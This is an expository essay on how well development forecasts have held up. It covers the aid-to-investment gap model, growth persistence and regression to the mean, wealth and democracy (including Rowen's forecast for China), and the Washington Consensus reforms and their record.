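Easterly tested the link from aid to investment with data on 88 countries between 1965 and 1995. If planners were right, extra aid worth 1 percent of national income should have raised investment by at least 1 percent of income. Six countries showed a statistically significant effect of that size. Two of these were Hong Kong and China, which received almost no aid, and the others were Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka. In 53 of the 88, investment tended to be lower when aid was higher.

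Easterly concluded only that aid and investment had not moved together as the planners assumed. The finding does not show that aid reduces investment, because a drought can produce the same pattern by cutting investment and bringing in more aid in the same year.

A forecast of growth from investment is conditional on the investment taking place. Easterly compared each country's growth with its investment rate a year earlier, in 138 countries with data between 1950 and 1992. The relationship was negative in 61 of them. Only Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia had a positive and significant relationship that passed through zero, as the formula requires, and gave a capital-output ratio between 2 and 5. Of these, only Tunisia also passed his test of the link from aid to investment, and with this many countries, one could easily pass both by chance.

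Comparing single years is a harsh test, since harvests and export prices also change growth from year to year and can hide a real effect of investment. Easterly acknowledged that economists do find that countries that invest more grow faster over long periods. But agencies were using the formula to plan the next few years, and the World Bank's program used a one-year lag, so the test matches how they used it.

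Defenders replied that investment is necessary for growth but not sufficient, because countries also need good policies. If so, a country should never grow fast without high investment. At an investment-to-growth ratio of 3.5, growth of 7 percent requires investment of 24.5 percent of income, but only 9 percent of the years with growth that fast met this requirement, as did 11 percent of the four-year periods of fast growth. Even at a very favorable ratio of 2, about half of the four-year periods fell short.

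Easterly then calculated how rich each country would have become if both assumptions had been true. He took the country's initial investment rate, added every later increase in aid, divided by 3.5 and subtracted population growth. Zambia started with a high investment rate and received a lot of aid, so under these assumptions it would have become an industrialized country by the 1990s, with an income of roughly $20,000 per person. Its actual income was well under $1,000. Investment fell as aid rose, and the price of copper, its main export, collapsed in the mid-1970s.

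The formula's predictions were poor for aid recipients in general, and Zambia's was among the worst. Chad, Mozambique, Guyana and Jamaica were predicted to be among the fastest-growing countries between 1961 and 1992, but their growth was disastrous. The formula also failed to predict the rapid growth of Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Across all the countries, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative, so a donor trying to identify the fastest growers would have done slightly better by choosing at random.

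### When forecasters ranked Africa above East Asia

Forecasters in the 1960s also judged countries by their income, population and culture, and many of them thought Africa had better prospects than East Asia. *Explaining Miracles* (Easterly 1995) reproduces a 1963 ranking of four developing regions by the economist Stephen Enke. He placed "Southeast Asia", his term for all of Asia south of Siberia and east of the Middle East, last, behind sub-Saharan Africa, on income per person, population pressure and how well its culture suited development.

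Forecasts for individual countries were no better. A World Bank mission to South Korea in the early 1960s said the government's target of 7.1 percent growth for 1962–66 far exceeded the economy's potential, but actual growth was 7.3 percent. The Bank was optimistic about the Philippines in 1957 and Burma in 1958, and both became two of the region's few poor performers. Chenery and Strout, whose gap model the agencies adopted, expected India and Pakistan to outgrow South Korea between 1962 and 1976. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, an early theorist of development, predicted that Sri Lanka would have a higher income per person than Taiwan or South Korea by 1976.

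In 1967, World Bank chief economist Andrew Kamarck credited seven African countries with the potential for 7 percent growth. According to Hosomi (1967), in a Japanese review of Kamarck's *The Economics of African Development*, he based this rate on the goal of African countries reaching an income of $400 per person by 1980. That required income per person to grow 5 percent a year while the population grew 2 percent. Kamarck knew this was fast, but pointed out that Japan, Taiwan and Israel had done it in the 1950s. Hosomi cautioned that it would depend on stable prices for export crops.

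All seven countries had negative growth per person between 1970 and 1988. Kamarck gave Ghana, Senegal, Ivory Coast, Gabon and Rhodesia as examples of countries that could reach the $400 goal, though these may not match the seven. Gabon, an oil producer, grew by more than 5 percent a year per person between 1960 and 1985. *Economic Growth in Africa, 1960–2000*, by Ndulu, O'Connell and colleagues, reports that income per person shrank by 0.2 percent a year in Ghana from 1961 to 2000 and grew by 0.6 percent a year in Ivory Coast.

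Kamarck had some reason for optimism. Incomes in much of Africa rose quickly in the 1960s, and Ndulu and O'Connell (1999), in *Governance and Growth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, write that growth faltered after the oil shock of 1973–74 and then turned into decline. Output per worker in 21 African countries grew by 1.8 percent a year between 1960 and 1973, then fell by 0.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1994. Investment collapsed, but the drop in capital accumulation accounts for only about a third of the slowdown. Most of the slowdown came from falling productivity, meaning that the same workers and equipment produced less, which the gap formula could not represent.

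Easterly collected mistaken forecasts, so his examples do not show how often forecasters in the 1960s were right, but they do show that the pessimists about Asia were mostly extrapolating from past growth. South Korea's income per person had grown by 0.1 percent a year in the first half of the century, and Taiwan's by 0.4 percent. A forecaster who predicted the world average growth rate for every region would have been too optimistic about Africa and too pessimistic about East Asia, but would not have ranked Africa above East Asia.

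### Why past growth is a poor guide

Growth rates persist too little for forecasters to rely on a country's recent record. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993) compared growth in output per worker across the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that every country kept its relative position. A country's growth in one decade therefore explained less than a tenth of the variation in the next. Thirty-year averages going back to 1870 gave similar results, so the low correlation was not due to the short periods compared.

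The traits economists use to explain growth, such as schooling and political stability, change little from one decade to the next, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. They therefore cannot explain why a country grows fast in one decade and slowly in the next. Easterly and colleagues found that much of the difference came from shocks, especially changes in the prices of a country's exports and imports. In the 1980s, a price improvement worth 1 percent of national income a year was associated with 0.85 percentage points of extra growth.

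There is a limit to how well any theory based on countries' fixed traits could explain differences in growth between them. If a third of the variation in growth over a decade comes from permanent differences between countries, then even a perfect measure of those differences would explain only about 60 percent of the variation over thirty years, and the rest would be luck.

Another possible reading of the same evidence is that worldwide technical progress sets the long-run growth rate for every country, while a country's policies and institutions determine how rich it is compared with others. A country's growth would then differ from the average mainly while it was moving to a new relative position. This fits the fact that relative incomes, unlike growth rates, are very stable. The correlation between income per person in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92. A prediction that today's rich countries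 will still be the rich ones in thirty years is usually right, but predicting which poor country will catch up is much harder.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the exercise with data for up to 142 countries and turned it into a forecasting method. On average, a country growing faster than the rest of the world keeps about 30 percent of its lead in the next decade. If a country's income per person grows by 8 percent a year when the world average is 2 percent, it can expect to keep 1.8 points of its 6-point lead, so the best guess for its next decade is 3.8 percent a year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because growth depends partly on luck, which does not carry over, and the countries at the top in any decade are mostly those that were lucky.

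Forecasters can draw the wrong lesson from rich countries. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.9 percent a year before the First World War, and someone who extended that rate from 1910 to 2010 would have been off by about 1 percent. But 1.9 percent is very close to the long-run average, so assuming that Denmark would grow at the average rate would have given much the same forecast.

Agencies have forecast that unusually fast or slow growth will last longer than it does. Pritchett and Summers examined the IMF's October 2013 forecasts for 185 countries. The IMF expected countries growing faster or slower than average to keep about 48 percent of that gap over the next few years, but in a comparable earlier period they had kept about 26 percent. So the forecasts were probably too high for most countries that had been growing fast.

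### China and India since 2013

Pritchett and Summers applied their method to China and India. From 2000 to 2010, output per person had grown by 9.7 percent a year in China and 6.0 percent in India. If both countries kept up that pace, their combined economies would be $42 trillion larger in 2033 than if they slowed as fast growers usually do. They argued that rapid growth usually ends, but did not claim to know why or when it would slow in either country. They thought China's authoritarian government made a sudden drop in growth more likely.

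According to official figures, growth per person in the first ten years of this forecast, 2013 to 2023, was about 5.6 percent a year in China and 4.8 percent in India. The table compares these rates with forecasts available at the time, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The regression forecast also allows for faster growth in poorer countries.

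| Forecast of yearly growth per person | China | India | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same growth as in 2000–2010 | 9.7% | 6.0% | 2.7 points |
| OECD, average for 2011–2030 | 6.6% | 6.7% | 1.5 points |
| Pritchett and Summers's regression, 2013–2023 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.6 points |
| Historical world average | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2 points |
| Actual, 2013–2023 | 5.6% | 4.8% | |

The regression was the most accurate, and its only information about China and India was their past growth and income. The OECD's forecast was more accurate than the world average. However, it runs to 2030, and the OECD may have expected growth to be fast early and slower later, which would make the forecast's error for these ten years larger.

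The IMF's forecasts were more accurate than the regression's, though over a shorter period. For 2014 to 2018 the IMF forecast growth per person of 6.5 percent a year in China and 5.1 percent in India. Actual growth was about 6.4 percent in China and a little over 6 percent in India, well above the regression's forecasts. Knowing a country's current condition seems to help for a few years, which is consistent with growth changing slowly within a decade but a lot from one decade to the next. The pandemic, which nobody had forecast, then pulled down the ten-year averages, especially India's.

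Pritchett and Summers's success also depends on which of their forecasts one scores. The table uses one of their most optimistic. Forecasting twenty years at once gave 3.9 percent for China and 3.0 percent for India, and allowing for the two countries' size gave about 3 to 4 percent for both over twenty years. All of these have been too low so far. Pritchett and Summers also noticed that booms last longer than slumps. Countries growing faster than average kept about 44 percent of their lead, while slow growers returned almost completely to the average within a decade.

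Two countries are a very small sample, and some economists believe that China's official figures overstate its growth, which would make the lower forecasts more accurate than they appear. The second half of the forecast period also hasn't ended. For 2023 to 2033, the regression implies annual growth per person of 3.3 percent in China and 3.9 percent in India. China reported total growth of 5 percent for 2024, and its population shrank, so its reported growth per person was slightly higher.

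## The forecast that richer countries become democracies

Modernization theorists expected economic growth to change a country's politics. The best-known statement of this idea is *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), in which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that the richer a nation is, "the greater the chances that it will sustain democracy".

Lipset sorted countries into more and less democratic groups, once for Latin America and once for Europe together with the English-speaking countries elsewhere. In the European group, income averaged $695 per person in the more democratic countries and $308 in the less democratic ones. In Latin America the averages were $171 and $119. The more democratic countries also had more cars, more city dwellers and more children in school. But Europe's less democratic countries were richer on average than Latin America's more democratic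 ones, so even these figures contain no single income at which countries become democracies. (Lipset used a stricter standard for Europe, which may account for part of this.)

He proposed several ways in which wealth could help democracy. In opinion surveys from different countries, educated people were more likely to tolerate opponents and to want more than one party. Workers with secure incomes can wait for gradual reform, so extremist parties appeal to them less. A large middle class votes for moderates. And when a country is rich enough, politicians who lose an election don't lose everything, so they have less reason to use force to stay in power.

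Lipset's article also quoted the sociologist Daniel Lerner, who had put similar findings from the Middle East into a fixed order in which cities grow, then literacy spreads, then mass media develop, and institutions such as voting follow from that. Egypt was more urban than Turkey but only half as literate, and Lerner blamed this imbalance for Egypt's unrest. Lipset was more cautious and acknowledged that Germany had been among Europe's best-educated countries and still became a dictatorship, but he argued that one exception does not refute a statistical relationship. His argument is fair, but it gives a forecaster no way of knowing whether the next country will be an exception.

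### Two readings of one correlation

Przeworski and Limongi's *Modernization* (1997) separated two readings of Lipset on why rich countries tend to be democracies. Growth might bring down dictatorships, or democracies might begin for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war, and then last longer where people are rich.

The second reading can account for the whole correlation by itself. Suppose 2 percent of dictatorships fall each year at every income level, while 12.5 percent of democracies fall each year in poor countries and 0.2 percent in rich ones. In the long run, the share of democracies will be 2 ÷ (2 + 12.5), or about 14 percent, among poor countries and 2 ÷ (2 + 0.2), or about 91 percent, among rich ones. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that growth turns dictatorships into democracies, although in this example dictatorships are no more likely to fall as income rises.

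Przeworski and Limongi then calculated the actual rates for 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out those that depended on oil.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that fell, per year | Democracies that fell, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
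| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Above 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The survival reading fits the data very well, since democracies fell less often at each higher income level. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies had spent 736 years in total above that income, including 252 years of economic crisis. Below it, 39 of 69 democracies fell. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that fighting to become dictator is less attractive in a rich country, because the winner gains less from taking everything and the country takes longer to rebuild what the fight destroys.

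They concluded that growth does little to bring dictatorships down, but their evidence for this is weaker. Dictatorships in the $5,001–6,000 range fell about nine times as often as the poorest ones. The rate was lower above $6,000, but only three dictatorships fell there in 62 years of observation, so one or two more would have raised it substantially. Boix and Stokes (2003) reanalyzed the same sample and found that development in poor and middle-income countries makes democracy more likely both to begin and to last.

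Przeworski and Limongi had stronger evidence about timing. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships grew over a long period and became fairly rich, which they defined as reaching $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely to be a democracy as a dictatorship. Portugal passed that income in 1973, and its dictatorship was gone by 1975. Spain passed it in 1964, but its dictatorship lasted until 1976. Singapore passed it in 1972 and was still a dictatorship, by their classification, in 1990.

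### Rich democracies since 1990

The rule about Argentina's income can now be checked against more than three decades of new cases. Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, when the country was probably already a little richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Hungary is harder to classify. Its income was far above the threshold in 2020, when the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, began to count it as an autocracy that holds elections. There had been no coup, but the governing party had spent a decade changing the electoral rules, the courts and the media in its own favor. Under Przeworski and Limongi's definition of democracy, which depends mainly on whether opponents can compete for office, Hungary would probably still have counted as a democracy.

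The United States has also become less democratic. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), it is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026) reports that its rank on the institute's index of liberal democracy fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The institute now classes it as an electoral democracy, so it is not an exception to the rule.

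The rule still has a good record, with one probable exception and one disputed one among dozens of rich democracies. However, it only covers the collapse of democracies. It did not predict that courts, legislatures and the press could lose this much independence in a country as rich as the United States.

### Rowen's date for China

In *The Short March* (1996), Henry Rowen, a professor of public policy at Stanford, used the first reading of Lipset, that wealth creates democracy, to forecast that China would become a democracy "around the year 2015".

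In a short version from the Hoover Institution, Rowen calculated that China's income would reach $7,000 per person in 2015 if it kept growing rapidly. He described this as the level at which democracy had become stable everywhere. At the time, Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave China zero out of 100 for political freedom. Rowen expected a rating of about 33 in 2015, the same as Taiwan's in 1984, and a much higher one soon afterward. He saw early signs of change in village elections, new criminal laws and newspapers that had to please readers to survive. He also warned that growth might stop, that the regime might crack down, or that "China might just be different".

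The numerical forecast was more modest than the headline. Taiwan in 1984 was a one-party state under martial law, so a China that matched the forecast exactly would not have been a democracy. The reasoning also has a gap, because the stability of democracies above $7,000 is evidence for the survival reading but implies little about whether a dictatorship that reaches $7,000 will become a democracy.

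Rowen revised the forecast twice. In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001) he recalculated China's income and moved the date to 2020, when he expected Freedom House to rate the country at least Partly Free. He assumed that income per person would grow 4.5 percent a year, from about $3,000 in 1998 to $7,500 in 2020. His main evidence was that all 31 countries above $7,500 were at least Partly Free in 1998, apart from those that depended on oil and other raw materials. He conceded that no strong theory explained the connection. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007) he returned to 2015 as the date for Partly Free and predicted that China would be Free by 2025.

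China's income grew faster than he had assumed in 2001. From his starting figure, and at the pace of the 2000s, it would have passed $7,500 in about 2009. Other estimates of Chinese purchasing power are lower. The Asian Century Institute's *China's democratic future* (2014) gives about $9,000 per person, or roughly $6,400 in 1998 dollars. Even from that level, growth of more than 5 percent a year would have taken China past $7,500 by about 2017.

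Freedom House rated China Not Free in 2015 and still does. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* gives China 9 points out of 100, the same as the year before, with 11 of 60 for civil liberties and −2 of 40 for political rights. A score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic makeup of a region. China's rating in 1998 was 7. Freedom House has changed its scoring since then, so the comparison is rough, but a naive forecast of no change would have been far closer than Rowen's 33.

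Rowen's forecast was conditional on growth, and the growth came, so the forecast counts as a failure. *The Longest March* (2018) partly defends the model. It reran Rowen's calculation and found that the model predicted democracy in China no earlier than 2030–35. If that is right, Rowen misread his own model, but a method is not much use for setting dates if two careful users can get results at least fifteen years apart.

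People also based policy advice on the forecast. Rowen urged the United States to make normal trade relations with China permanent and to stop obstructing its entry into the World Trade Organization. He described the tacit deal as a bet by Washington that a rich China would become democratic. The United States passed a law in 2000 to make the trade status permanent, and China joined the organization in 2001, though there were commercial reasons for both.

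### Comparing countries with themselves

In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) challenged Lipset in a different way, asking whether higher income makes countries democratic at all. Something else in a country's past, such as how Europeans colonized it, might have made it both rich and democratic.

They dealt with this by adding country fixed effects, which remove each country's lasting traits, measured or not, from the comparison. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, which in a simple comparison counts as evidence for Lipset. Fixed effects remove that lasting difference, so the test is whether Colombia became more democratic, relative to the world trend, when it became richer.

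Acemoglu and colleagues used data on 150 countries, mostly at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, and a democracy score from 0 to 1. Without fixed effects, 10 percent higher income was associated with a score about 0.007 higher five years later, a small difference given that the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5. With fixed effects, the figure fell to about 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no relationship between changes in income and changes in democracy from 1900 to 2000.

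Income and democracy do correlate over the past 500 years. Around 1500 most societies were undemocratic and had similar incomes, and those that later became more democratic also grew faster. Acemoglu and colleagues think countries set off on different paths at a few critical moments, and that European colonization was one of them for much of the world. Once they accounted for early limits on rulers, the date of independence and population density in 1500, the 500-year relationship disappeared among former colonies. In a companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), they also argued that income does not cause democracies to last.

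Whether income itself protects democracy matters less for forecasting than for advice. If the same historical causes make a country both rich and democratic, its income is still a good predictor of whether its democracy will last, even though raising the income of a poor democracy might do nothing to protect it.

The method discards all the lasting differences between countries, which are most of the evidence. It also works poorly for countries that already have the top score. Denmark cannot score higher however rich it gets, so its growth looks like evidence that income has no effect. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the approach was bound to produce insignificant results, and that a small change in the estimation restores a strong effect of income. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*,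 found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries.

### Longer periods and departing dictators

The political scientist Carles Boix questioned samples that begin in 1950, because they leave out the years in which many of the richest countries became democracies. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), he began in the early nineteenth century, when hardly any country was democratic. He found that income made democracies more likely to begin and to last, even with country fixed effects. The international order also mattered. The share of liberal democracies was highest when democratic powers dominated, as after the Cold War, and lowest when authoritarian powers did, as under the Holy Alliance that Russia, Austria and Prussia formed in 1815.

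The political scientist Daniel Treisman found in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015) that higher income leads to more democracy mostly over 10 to 20 years, which is why the effect is hard to see over five. The breakthrough tends to come only after the dictator has left office, and in the short run faster growth helps the dictator stay. Reformers in authoritarian states tend either to democratize or to lose power quickly, so the rulers who last are rarely reformers. Treisman (2020) extended the argument to other shocks that can trigger democratization, including economic crises and military defeats.

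Spain fits this account well. It had been rich enough for more than a decade when Francisco Franco died in 1975, and the dictatorship ended the next year. China changed leaders in 2002 and 2012 without opening its political system, but it was poorer then, so these cases are weak evidence against Treisman. His account is easier to use for explaining a past transition than for predicting when one will happen, because a forecaster would also need to know when the ruler will die or lose power.

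### Good averages and poor dates

The claim that wealth helps democracies survive has produced better forecasts than the claim that wealth creates them. A forecaster who said in 1990 that rich democracies would remain democracies would have been right nearly every time. Boix and Treisman have good evidence that wealth creates democracy, but the main forecast based on that claim to give a date failed. World income per person has roughly doubled since 1978, yet by the V-Dem Institute's measure the level of democracy the average person lives under is back where it was that year.

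Even if wealth does bring down dictatorships, a country's wealth may not predict when its dictatorship will fall. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorships with per capita incomes above $5,000 fell at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, against 2.1 percent for dictatorships in general. At those rates, about 44 of 100 rich dictatorships would fall within ten years, compared with 19 of 100 dictatorships in general. This difference could be useful to a foundation or foreign ministry that deals with many countries at once.

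The same rate implies a very wide range of dates for a single country. Half of such dictatorships would fall within 12 years, but one in ten would fall within two years and one in ten would last more than 39. If China passed Rowen's income mark in 2017 and this rate applied there, the country would have about an even chance of a transition by 2029 and a one in ten chance of still being a dictatorship after 2056.

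## The Washington Consensus and its growth promises

By the 1980s many development economists believed that a country's growth depended more on its government's policies than on its natural resources, capital or schools. Rostow had predicted growth from a country's stage of development, and aid planners had predicted it from the investment rate. In the new forecasts, growth would follow if a government adopted the right policies.

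The best-known set of such policies is the Washington Consensus, a list of ten reforms that the economist John Williamson drew up in 1989. Williamson had argued at a seminar that Latin American governments deserved debt relief because they were pursuing sensible policies. Hans Singer, who had applied the investment formula to development planning in 1952, asked him what these policies were. Williamson (2000), in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, calls his answer the lowest common denominator of the advice that Washington's institutions, chiefly the IMF, the World Bank and the US Treasury, were giving the region.

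### The ten reforms

1. Fiscal discipline: keep budget deficits small enough that the government need not print money to cover them.
2. Spending priorities: move public money toward primary schools, basic health care and infrastructure.
3. Tax reform: lower the top rates and tax more people and activities.
4. Interest rates: let markets set them.
5. Exchange rate: keep the currency cheap enough for exporters to compete.
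6. Trade: reduce tariffs and other limits on imports.
7. Foreign direct investment: let foreign companies set up or buy businesses.
8. Privatization: sell state-owned firms.
9. Deregulation: remove rules that stop firms from entering or leaving an industry.
10. Property rights: make ownership legally secure, including for poor people without formal title to their homes.

The Washington Consensus is not a stage theory, because Williamson gave the reforms no order, timetable or growth rate, and he wrote the list for one region at one time. It contains at most one of the five claims that make up a stage theory, the claim about causes, since he thought these policies would help countries develop. But he admits that he would have written much the same list for Africa or Asia, and that this made it easier for others to read it as a manifesto for all places and times.

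He also admits to mistakes. The fifth item was closer to his own opinion than to the view in Washington, where most economists probably wanted exchange rates either firmly fixed or freely floating. The fourth item should have mentioned bank supervision, because banks that are suddenly free to compete can lend recklessly and leave taxpayers with the losses.

### From a list to a sequence

Rodrik (2006), in *Goodbye Washington Consensus, Hello Washington Confusion?*, describes how the advice shrank to a slogan, "Stabilize, privatize, and liberalize". Economists broadly agreed on stabilizing first, but the order of the other steps varied. When prices double every few months, a farmer who gets more for maize cannot tell whether buyers want more maize or money is losing value. Opening the economy to imports at such a time exposes firms to competition while they have little idea what is profitable.

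Growth was the last step in the sequence. In the IMF's magazine, Finance & Development (2006), the World Bank economists Roberto Zagha, Gobind Nankani and Indermit Gill recall that economists prescribed the same policies for landlocked Uganda, unstable Argentina and formerly communist Ukraine, regardless of their histories or institutions. An adviser could now predict a country's future from the reforms it had completed, much as Rostow had predicted it from the stage a country had reached.

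Governments often went further than the list. Many opened their economies to short-term foreign lending, which Williamson had left out because he did not believe Washington agreed on it. He later blamed this policy for spreading the East Asian crisis of 1997 beyond Thailand. According to Williamson, the economist Ravi Kanbur thought IMF and World Bank staff demanded more liberalization than they expected to get, as a negotiating tactic, and so came to seem more extreme than they were.

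When growth disappointed, reformers added "second-generation" reforms, mostly concerning institutions. Rodrik lists ten of them to match the original ten, among them action against corruption, flexible labor markets, independent central banks and social safety nets. A 2005 IMF study of Latin America concluded that reforms had been uneven and incomplete. Anne Krueger, then the second-ranking official at the IMF, gave a speech titled "Meant Well, Tried Little, Failed Much".

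This defense is plausible because one reform can fail when another is missing. Cutting tariffs reduces government revenue, so the budget suffers unless another tax replaces it. Workers who lose jobs in protected factories need new employers, and those employers need banks willing to lend to them. But Rodrik complains that the added reforms often seem to include whatever a government has not yet had a chance to do. With such a list, nobody could show that a country had completed the reforms and still failed to grow.

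### Adjustment loans and their projections

Much of this advice reached governments through structural adjustment loans, which the IMF and the World Bank made conditional on economic reforms. The World Bank made its first such loans in 1980. Two years later Mexico defaulted on its foreign debts, private lenders withdrew from much of the developing world, and many governments had nowhere else to borrow. In October 1985 the US Treasury secretary, James Baker, told the annual meeting of the two institutions in Seoul that the debtor countries should reform in order to grow again.

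Typically, a government was running out of foreign currency. Its officials negotiated a program with IMF staff and signed a letter promising, for example, to devalue the currency, reduce the budget deficit and limit bank lending. The IMF paid out its loan in installments and could withhold the next one if the government missed its targets. The World Bank might add a loan tied to changes such as lower tariffs or the sale of state firms. Unlike a loan for a dam, this loan could pay for imports in general. Other creditors often waited for an IMF program before they agreed to postpone repayments.

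The World Bank's growth projections usually came from the investment-gap model. The IMF relied on financial programming, in which staff had to assume a growth rate before they could calculate anything else. Suppose a country's money supply is 100 billion pesos, and staff expect output to grow by 4 percent and prices by 10 percent. People and firms will then want to hold about 14.4 billion more pesos. The banking system can create this money by buying foreign currency or by lending at home. If the program aims to add 5 billion pesos' worth of foreign currency to reserves, domestic lending can rise by the remaining 9.4 billion, which becomes the limit in the government's letter to the IMF.

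Now suppose that output does not grow. People want only 10 billion more pesos, so the same 9.4 billion of lending leaves room for 0.6 billion of reserves. The government has kept its promise on lending, but the program has missed its target because the growth assumption was wrong.

Both sides had reasons to assume fast growth. A high growth forecast raises projected tax revenue, makes old debts look easier to repay and allows smaller spending cuts. An official who insists on a lower forecast has to ask for harsher cuts or for creditors to accept losses, both of which are unpopular.

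A 2021 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined growth under IMF programs from 2008 to 2019. It found that growth had consistently fallen short of projections, but it did not find that the programs had generally made growth worse than it would have been without them.

Greece is an extreme example, though it was a rich country that could not devalue because it used the euro. Under Greece's 2010 program, the IMF projected that the economy would shrink by 5.5 percent between 2009 and 2012, but it shrank by 17 percent. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh later found that forecasters early in the European crisis had underestimated how much budget cuts reduce output.

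Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, cites a 2001 study by the World Bank researchers Paul Collier and David Dollar, which predicted that policy reform in developing countries would speed up growth and halve world poverty rates. Easterly objected that the apparent link between policy and growth depended on a few countries with extreme policies and weakened under other statistical methods.

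### Two lost decades

Income per person in the median developing country grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1979 but did not grow between 1980 and 1998. If the earlier pace had continued, it would have been more than 50 percent higher by 1998. Easterly documented the change in 2001 and called the later period "the lost decades". The change puzzled him because schooling, health, infrastructure and several measures of policy had generally improved, and the standard formulas predicted that these improvements would raise growth. He suspected worldwide causes, including higher interest rates, heavier debts and slower growth in the rich countries that bought the developing world's exports.

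Milanovic (2005), in *Why Did the Poorest Countries Fail to Catch Up?*, found that median growth per person in the poorest countries had also been zero over two decades, although theory implied that freer trade and more similar policies would help them catch up. He mainly blamed war and civil conflict, which the lists of economic reforms did not cover.

In 2005 the World Bank published *Economic Growth in the 1990s*, a review of the decade of reform. Zagha, who led the review, and two colleagues summarize the surprises in *Finance & Development*. In the former communist countries, output fell further and for longer than expected, and even the best performers took more than a decade to regain their starting income. Africa did not take off. Financial crises hit Mexico, East Asia, Russia, Brazil, Turkey and Argentina between 1994 and 2001. Most developing countries that received large private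 capital inflows had a crisis. The exceptions were Chile, China and India, which had all restricted those inflows.

The reviewers concluded that expectations about reform had been "unrealistic", and that governments had often confused a principle with one way of applying it. Governments can open to trade, for example, by cutting tariffs, by refunding the duties that exporters pay on imported parts, or by setting up zones where exporters pay no duties. Brazil cut its trade barriers quickly in the early 1990s, without much concern for whether its exchange rate let manufacturers compete. India cut its barriers slowly and kept its currency competitive, which gave firms time to adjust and export.

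The review also found that successful countries mostly avoided bad years. Income per person fell about once every three years in the average developing country, and half as often in East Asia. South Korea had only three such years between 1961 and the time of the review. Frequent declines can therefore leave a country behind even if it grows quickly in good years.

### Growth in China, India and Vietnam

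China and India, the two largest developing countries, grew very fast during the lost decades. Rodrik points out that both relied more on markets than before but kept high trade barriers, privatized little and intervened heavily in industry through the 1990s. He remarks that their failure would have been better evidence for the Washington Consensus than their success was. An adviser who ranked countries by their progress on the ten reforms in the years after 1990 would have put both well behind Argentina, whose economy collapsed in 2001–02.

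China's farm reform took a different route. After 1978, farming families still had to sell a fixed quota of grain to the state at a low price, but they could sell anything above the quota for more. This gave them a reason to grow more while the state kept its cheap grain, so few people lost out and resisted the change. The government later applied a similar two-price system to industry. Vietnam, which the World Bank's review also counts among the growing countries, began its market reforms in 1986, kept a large state sector and joined the World Trade Organization only in 2007.

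Supporters of reform can reasonably reply that all three countries grew faster after moving toward markets. Private farming, exports and foreign investment are all compatible with Williamson's list. These cases are therefore weak evidence against market reform in general, but they do refute the idea that a country must complete a standard package, in a standard order, before it can grow fast. Rodrik advises finding whatever is holding back growth in a particular country and fixing that first. If firms do not invest because courts fail to protect their property, for example, cheaper credit won't help.

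### Did reform help?

Williamson complains that critics turned his list into a synonym for the belief that markets can handle everything. He agrees that this belief offers little to the poor, but his list included spending on primary health and education, and he had never proposed a minimal state. His complaint is fair, but it does not show whether the ten reforms worked.

The evidence has become more favorable since the early 2000s. Easterly (2019), in *In Search of Reforms for Growth*, used data up to 2015 and partly reversed his earlier judgment. He looked at extreme policy outcomes, such as annual inflation above 40 percent or a black market price for dollars more than 40 percent above the official rate. Until the early 1990s, more than 35 percent of countries had at least one such extreme. These extremes gradually became rare afterward. The share of countries with inflation above 20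 percent peaked in 1995, at about 40 percent.

During part of the lost decades, many countries had not yet met the condition on which the growth forecast depended, so those years were not a fair test of it. Easterly now thinks that he and others judged the reforms too early.

The table sets his figures beside those in *The Baker Hypothesis* (Chari, Henry and Reyes, 2021), which compares growth in the ten years before and after each country brought down inflation or opened to trade.

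| Countries | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1980–98 and 1999–2015, per person | 0.1% | 1.8% | Easterly |
| Latin America, same periods, per person | 0.4% | 2.1% | Easterly |
| 92 countries with an extreme policy in 1980–98, per person | 0.7% | 2.1% | Easterly |
| 52 countries without one, per person | 2.3% | 1.7% | Easterly |
| 25 countries that ended high inflation, total | 1.6% | 4.2% | Chari |
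| 28 countries that ended moderate inflation, total | 4.1% | 5.5% | Chari |
| 64 countries that opened to trade, total | 1.7% | 4.4% | Chari |

Growth rose in 52 of the 64 countries that opened to trade, so a few big successes do not explain the average. Growth in a comparison group of rich countries stayed flat.

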